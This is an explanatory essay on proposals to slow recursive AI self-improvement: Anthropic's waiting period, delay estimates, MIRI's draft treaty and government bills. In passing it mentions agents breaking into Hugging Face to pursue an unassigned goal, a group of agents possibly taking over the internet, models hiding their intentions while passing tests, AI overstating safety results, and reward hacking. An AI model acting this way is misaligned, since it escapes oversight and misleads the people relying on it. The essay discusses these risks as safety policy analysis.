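In 2023, Amodei opposed slowing AI down because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI systems could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

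He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a federal law with five elements, including a speed limit on RSI. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

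As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Safety research is exempt, and safety and security staff may use the new model during the wait (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

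If each generation of models has to wait a fixed time before helping to build the next, the wait slows the loop most when the loop is fastest. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 successive generations in a year, and a 60-day wait allows at most six. In the equation for software progress, the time per doubling can shrink without limit, but it could not if each doubling depended on a new model that had to complete the wait first. The wait matters less today because new generations take months to train anyway.

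### How much time a wait would buy

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) gives what he considers a generous estimate of the benefit of waiting 14 days for each new generation of Claude. If six more generations would lead to an AI that nobody could stop, the waits would delay it by 84 days. He assumes that no research happens during each wait.

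In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model during each 14-day wait for a new one. Suppose each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the one before. The work done during the wait would have taken about 11.7 days with the new model, so each wait would delay research by about 2.3 days, and six waits would delay it by 14. If each model instead doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay it by seven days, and six would delay it by 42.

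More detailed forecasts give similar results. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same organisation's latest model, so the two estimates are not independent.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
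|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | | | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

These delays are all much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run delays dangerous abilities even less, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland's model gives a delay of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

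Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater abilities, so a company might avoid the wait by releasing many slightly better versions to its own researchers. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that regulators compare each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up. If each version were 3 per cent better on some measure and the limit were 10 per cent, the fourth would have to wait. Developers would also send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version to prove when its waiting period began.

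### Criticism of Anthropic

Häggström's main objection is moral. Amodei wants a longer wait for the whole industry but will not adopt one alone, and Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei answers that a company that delays alone loses significant ground to its competitors. He calls even six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says that Anthropic may extend the 14-day wait, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

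If only Anthropic adopted a longer wait, whether it helped would depend on how soon a rival could take its place. If a rival two months behind keeps going at full speed, Anthropic can delay the most advanced AI by at most about two months before the rival overtakes it. This argument is sound for a single company, but it applies to every leading company, so if they all accept it, nobody slows down. It also gives Anthropic a reason to want the 60- to 90-day law, which would disadvantage it less than acting alone.

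The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, had condemned Anthropic 12 days before the second essay. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) announced that its co-founders, Tegmark and Aguirre, had signed a statement against the company with others including a co-founder of xAI and Steven Pinker. Tegmark accused Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling investors that RSI was its competitive advantage. Aguirre wanted the company to stop pursuing RSI immediately and to push for a law requiring its competitors to stop too.

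In his essay, Amodei rejects the first demand and partly meets the second by calling for a binding law, though one that would slow RSI and prevent only its most extreme form. Critics already had reasons to distrust Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute says that in 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause unsafe development. When Anthropic suggested international coordination to slow or pause AI earlier that year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. The 14-day wait and the delayed training run are at least real sacrifices, though small, and outside evaluators can check whether Anthropic keeps to them.

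Another dispute is whether Anthropic should compete at all. Amodei believes that a leading company can set an example on safety that others follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company can set such an example to some extent without leading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this admission as a reason not to lead. He thinks the safety standards that Anthropic encourages are still woefully inadequate, so spreading them does not justify a race that brings superintelligence closer.

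Lifland accepts the waiting period as a good first step, but he expects alignment to take many years of work, even with help from AI, whereas Amodei hopes that a year or two would make a great difference. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to seek an agreement with China, and limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Unlike a waiting period, this limit would slow research by both old and new models. Both men judge the proposal by whether safeguards would be ready before the danger arrives, and they disagree because nobody knows how long those safeguards will take to develop.

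### The case for automating safety research

Limiting all automated research would also hold back research that could make AI safer. In an earlier example, a dangerous capability was due in year 10 and the safeguard in year 12. If AI made all research twice as fast from the start, they would arrive in years 5 and 6, and the gap would shrink from two years to one. If AI doubled the speed of capability research but made safety research only 1.5 times as fast, they would arrive in years 5 and 8, and the gap would grow to three years. For the safeguard to come first in that case, AI would have to make safety research more than 2.4 times as fast.

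There is some evidence that AI can do such work. Noahpinion describes a test in which Anthropic asked its models to propose and test ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 per cent. The result is impressive, but it covers a single problem with a clear numerical score, and *AI Takeoff* argues that AI improves fastest on work that can be scored this way.

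Much of alignment resembles a kind of judgement described in *AI Takeoff*, in which a better measurement may not mean a better result. For example, a training method can make a model behave well in every test while the model hides what it would do with more power. Capability researchers face the same difficulty, but customers and failed products eventually lead them to correct their mistakes. A mistake about whether a superintelligent system is aligned might be impossible to correct.

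People would also have to trust the automated researchers. An AI that overstated its results would be a nuisance in capability research, where people can test a new method by running it, but in safety research it could persuade a company to release a dangerous model. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not let AI systems judge evidence of safety unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. Finding that reason is part of alignment, so AI can take over experiments and programming well before people can safely let it decide which findings to believe.

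### Separating safety research from capability research

Anthropic's exemption for safety work would favour safety research if the company could keep it separate from its other research. If Anthropic finished a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait for other research would give safety staff sole use of the best model 16 per cent of the time. A 60-day wait would give them sole use two-thirds of the time.

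Some safety work is easy to separate from work that makes AI more capable. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models found many of them. Fixing these issues makes the company's models harder to steal without making the next model more intelligent. Testing for dangerous behaviour is similar, although a developer may learn from a test how to make a model more useful.

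Research on training is much harder to classify. A team might use a new model to design a grader that AI agents cannot fool. This would reduce reward hacking, but it could also make the next model more capable, because developers need reliable grades to teach agents new skills. If Anthropic had made its promise in 2017, the first experiments on learning from human preferences would have counted as safety research, even though they later helped to produce ChatGPT. The promise covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so it depends on what researchers intend and may not cover capability spillover from safety research.

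The rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments* would allow only safety testing during the wait. This would make it easier for an auditor to enforce, since a company would have no legitimate reason to let the new model write training code or design experiments for its successor. But it would also stop the company from using its best model for alignment research. That loss is small if the wait is 14 days, but if it is the 90 days or more that critics prefer, safety researchers could lose much of the time the wait was meant to give them.

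A company could instead set aside a fixed share of its computing power for safety. For example, it might have to devote a third of the computing used by its automated researchers to approved safety projects. Jurkovic recommends that outsiders start measuring how companies divide their computing, as groundwork for a pause. Evaluators with access to a company's records could add up the hours its chips spent on each project. They would still have to read the research to tell whether a project listed under safety was mainly making the next model more capable.

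## Agreements and laws that restrict AI research

Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, and the company decides what counts as safety research. A treaty or law could bind its competitors too, but it would have to describe the forbidden research clearly enough for an inspector to recognise it. The most detailed attempt so far is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published in November 2025.

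*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The two governments would form an Executive Council, with a technical body under it to set limits and organise inspections, and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for this yet. They offer the text as a goal that governments could approach in stages, starting with steps such as a joint promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals.

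### Why limits on computing need limits on research

The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for work such as medicine and self-driving cars |
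| More than 10²³ to modify a model that already exists | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as many operations as the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move them to a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory has about that many, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Sixteen chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so 10²⁴ would take them about two years.

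These limits would not stay effective for long if research continued. On average, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. A single breakthrough can bring more than a year's average progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. To maintain the same protection, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues would restrict research mainly to avoid this.

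The computing limits also help enforce the research limits. Inspectors would read the code for every run above 10²² operations, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Researchers would also struggle to test whether a promising idea worked at a large scale.

### What counts as forbidden research

The draft restricts only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

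- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or greatly reduce the computing it needs
- methods for training a model on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or for getting round the computing limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. They don't include brain-inspired AI or connectomics on the restricted list, but they want governments to be able to add either field if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. That could stop some of the brain mapping that Byrnes recommends to help with alignment.

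A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which it would monitor and review, and "prohibited" work. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work, or let anyone under their jurisdiction do it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

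For training runs, the draft avoids relying on researchers' intentions, as Anthropic's promise does. If a run exceeds the limits without permission, governments are to assume that it was meant to produce superintelligence.

### Three test cases

The draft clearly restricts a method that trains a general language model to the same standard with a tenth of the computing, because a run of 10²³ operations could then produce a model as good as one trained at the upper limit. A method that saves 5 per cent is harder to classify, since the article covers only methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. But 22 such savings in a row would cut it by about two-thirds, as much as a normal year of progress. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The technical body would have to choose between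 this stricter standard and the article's wording.

The draft permits an interpretability tool that shows when a model is lying, because the tool does not train anything. But interpretability research can also advance capabilities. The draft would probably have allowed the research on induction heads, but it would have restricted work on the more efficient H3 design that this research helped to inspire. Officials could classify interpretability as controlled research and review the findings. Hobbhahn and Chan also wanted a few trusted people to see risky findings first, but did not suggest that the US and Chinese governments choose those people.

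The draft encourages projects such as a model that finds tumours in scans. This model would need no approval below 10²² operations, and the technical body could allow it even above 10²⁴. The developers of a medical adviser based on a general language model might improve its diagnoses with a new way of training it to reason. If the method worked equally well for programming, its medical purpose would not exempt it from the restrictions. The developers could still use approved techniques, up to 10²³ operations.

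All three verdicts depend on what else people could do with a result, and researchers often do not know that until they have the result. The draft therefore requires each country to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

### Finding forbidden research

A new algorithm fits on a laptop, so it is easier to hide than a large computing centre, which uses a lot of electricity. The draft agreement therefore relies mostly on monitoring people. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. US and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum.

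Governments could also request inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies, which would keep watching under the draft.

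Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because few people do the relevant research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people, and that the police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest. On that guess, 70 of the 70,000 conference attendees would continue. It might be possible to watch that many people, but a few people with ordinary computers could be enough to develop a new kind of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that such small projects would be hard to detect.

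A bigger problem is that these estimates count only people. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing AI was probably not capable enough to advance AI research much, so they focused on preventing new training. They warned that if AI could substantially automate this research, inspectors would also have to check what people used existing models for, which is more intrusive. Given the speed-up that METR has since measured at Anthropic, an agreement signed now would probably need those checks from the start.

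### What governments have proposed

Governments have so far paid more attention to AI systems than to kinds of research. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to let independent evaluators test models before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could bring states together when AI passes certain capability levels. The statement is not binding and does not restrict any research direction. MIRI's draft depends on both the United States and China, and neither was on the published list of signatories.

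A week later, the Future of Life Institute's policy director responded by calling for limits on research itself in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026).

Two Democrats and a Republican in the US Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. The act would require safety plans and incident reports from leading AI companies, and give the government emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). These measures apply to systems, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits could slow a company's research as a whole, but would not single out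 a research direction. A company would face the same limit whether it improved its models with better algorithms or more chips. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

A California bill, SB 27, introduced on 7 December 2026, comes closer to regulating research. It would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion in the past year on developing leading models. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that from April 2027 such a company could use only a set share of its computing for this work, and would have to wait before using a new model to automate it. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses it in *RTFB*, although a year earlier he would have been too worried about officials implementing it badly. The bill would limit the amount of research and the tools used for it,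 but not the subject, so a company could use its whole allowance on the most dangerous direction.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The clearest restriction on a research topic came from the US National Security Agency. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, 2026). The companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they were withholding their methods and had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

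This request covers a subject that people study with AI, whichever model they use. It would not stop anyone from making AI more capable, and so would do little to delay general AI. But it is a good example of the order-of-arrival test, because a safeguard already exists in the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards, and both plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027. Keeping the attacks secret gives other organisations time to switch too.

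The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that we cannot assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses independently, which supports her argument. If others are likely to find such weaknesses soon, a pause mainly delays the people who would warn the public.

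### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research without a treaty. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary rules for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. In 2024, scientists called for mirror bacteria not to be created. This is a closer parallel to superintelligence because neither exists yet.

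Many molecules of life occur in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Science, December 2024), the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, because they identify microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Most viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have the same difficulty. An escaped strain might therefore spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

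They could not test this directly without making a mirror bacterium, which they thought was at least ten years away. Their evidence was a technical report of about 300 pages that reviewed what biologists already knew about immunity, ecology and the construction of artificial cells. They recommended that nobody try to create a mirror bacterium and that funders not support such work, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

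Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the risks. Charitable donors paid for a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to hold discussions about what to do next. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Biologists still disagree about where to stop on the way to a living mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins that could be useful as drugs, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium.

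AI research lacks most of the features that made agreement on mirror bacteria possible. Nobody was selling mirror bacteria, and biologists could still pursue most of the medical benefits by making mirror molecules without a living cell. A mirror bacterium is also a definite object whose danger follows from the property that defines it, and Sandberg thinks foresight works in such cases. Companies already earn money from the work that leads toward superintelligence, and nobody knows at what point that work becomes dangerous.

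AI researchers also disagree more about the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task.

Long, hidden reasoning may be the closest match in AI to mirror bacteria, since no leading model is known to use it yet. But companies have a commercial reason to adopt it, whereas almost nobody had a commercial reason to make mirror bacteria.

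### Whether bans move research elsewhere

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett's worry that a long ban on AI progress would need a global police state. Research could move to countries with fewer rules, and better algorithms could eventually let someone build general AI on a personal computer.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers therefore propose that countries in the agreement stop selling AI chips to those outside it, impose sanctions on any that try to build superintelligence, and use cyberattacks or air strikes as a last resort. These measures would make it harder to move research abroad,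 but they could also start a war.

The research ban is meant to address the worry about personal computers. If algorithms stop improving, governments have no reason to monitor what people do on their computers at home. This is a good reason to restrict research as well as computing, but the ban works only if it holds almost everywhere, because one efficient method published anonymously could be copied around the world in a day.

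A ban also gives researchers who continue a reason to hide their work, which would prevent colleagues from reading and criticising it. These researchers may be the least careful, since careful people are more likely to obey. But those who continue would have less money and fewer chips, and recruiting would be risky because a recruit might report them.

In its research agenda, MIRI rates a coordinated halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for locking in something harmful, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, governments would be tracking researchers for decades to prevent something that was not imminent.

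### Whether a pause stores up progress

Christiano warned in 2023 that holding back useful methods could lead to a sudden burst of investment later. A pause could end in a similar burst. Suppose governments agree to limit only the amount of computing, and the agreement collapses after five years. If algorithms have kept improving threefold each year, the same chips would be 243 times as effective, and developers could use all of that improvement at once.

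A research ban would prevent much of this build-up, but chips could still accumulate. The draft lets the Executive Council limit annual chip production. It also requires a country to give a year's notice before leaving, and to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. A country that broke the agreement would do neither. Scher and colleagues concede that it might then build superintelligence quickly, whereas it could need a decade or more if nobody had kept any chips or chip factories. They accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI.

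A sudden jump would be less dangerous if researchers had used the pause to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only once the field has a years-long record of solving alignment problems, among other conditions. But an agreement can collapse before then, and the jump could come while alignment is still unsolved.

### Free inquiry and safety research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but their draft would stop people from teaching and publishing some of it. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person is a private citizen. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine called The Progressive from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped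 the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people, because the methods that might lead to superintelligence also improve ordinary software.

Restrictions could hold back safety research too. Above 10²² operations, developers could use only techniques on the approved list. A team with a new way of training models to be honest could test it on a small model, but would need permission to try it on a larger one. Either the United States or China could veto the change. The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, but these would not necessarily cover research on better ways to train models.

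During a halt, researchers could still study existing models, which may be enough for many safety problems. But if Christiano is right that the most valuable safety work needs models that are close to dangerous, a halt would delay that work as well as the dangerous models.

A halt could also free people to work on safety. In 1994, the International Science and Technology Center began supporting former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful research. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs. If a tenth of the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies moved to alignment, the field would gain 500 people. Governments would probably have to pay them, because companies that could no longer build stronger models would have less money and less reason to do so.
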